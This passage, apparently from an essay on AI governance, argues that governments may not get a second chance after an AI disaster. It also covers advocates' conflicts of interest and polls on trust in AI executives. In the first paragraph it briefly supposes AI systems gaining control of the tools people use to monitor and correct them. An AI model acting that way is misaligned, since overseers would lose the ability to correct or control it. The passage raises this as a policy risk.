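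The most important difference between cyber and AI is that a government may not get to learn from its first AI disaster. The Pentagon was able to clean up after Agent.btz, but if AI systems gained control of the tools people use to monitor and correct them, recovery might be impossible. Nobody knows how likely this is, and the skeptics may be right. But the shock account describes institutions that improve after they fail, which is little help with a failure they cannot recover from. Even a modest chance of such a failure justifies building some institutions early and accepting that part of the effort may be wasted.

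Finally, the champions stand to gain from what they advocate, though this doesn't show that they are wrong or insincere. Schmidt invested in AI companies while advising the government on AI. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, four months after he retired. Company leaders who ask for legislation might expect the rules to burden smaller rivals more than their own companies, and METR would get more work if the government required independent investigations.

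The public seems to distrust AI executives but believe their warnings. In a poll that Basu cites, 74 percent of Americans said they lack trust in AI executives, while in another poll 60 percent of voters thought those executives were telling the truth about real dangers. This combination is sensible. A company's warning about its own product is worth taking seriously because it may reduce sales or invite regulation. Officials should be more suspicious of the company's preferred remedy, and should seek advice on remedies from people who won't profit from the choice.
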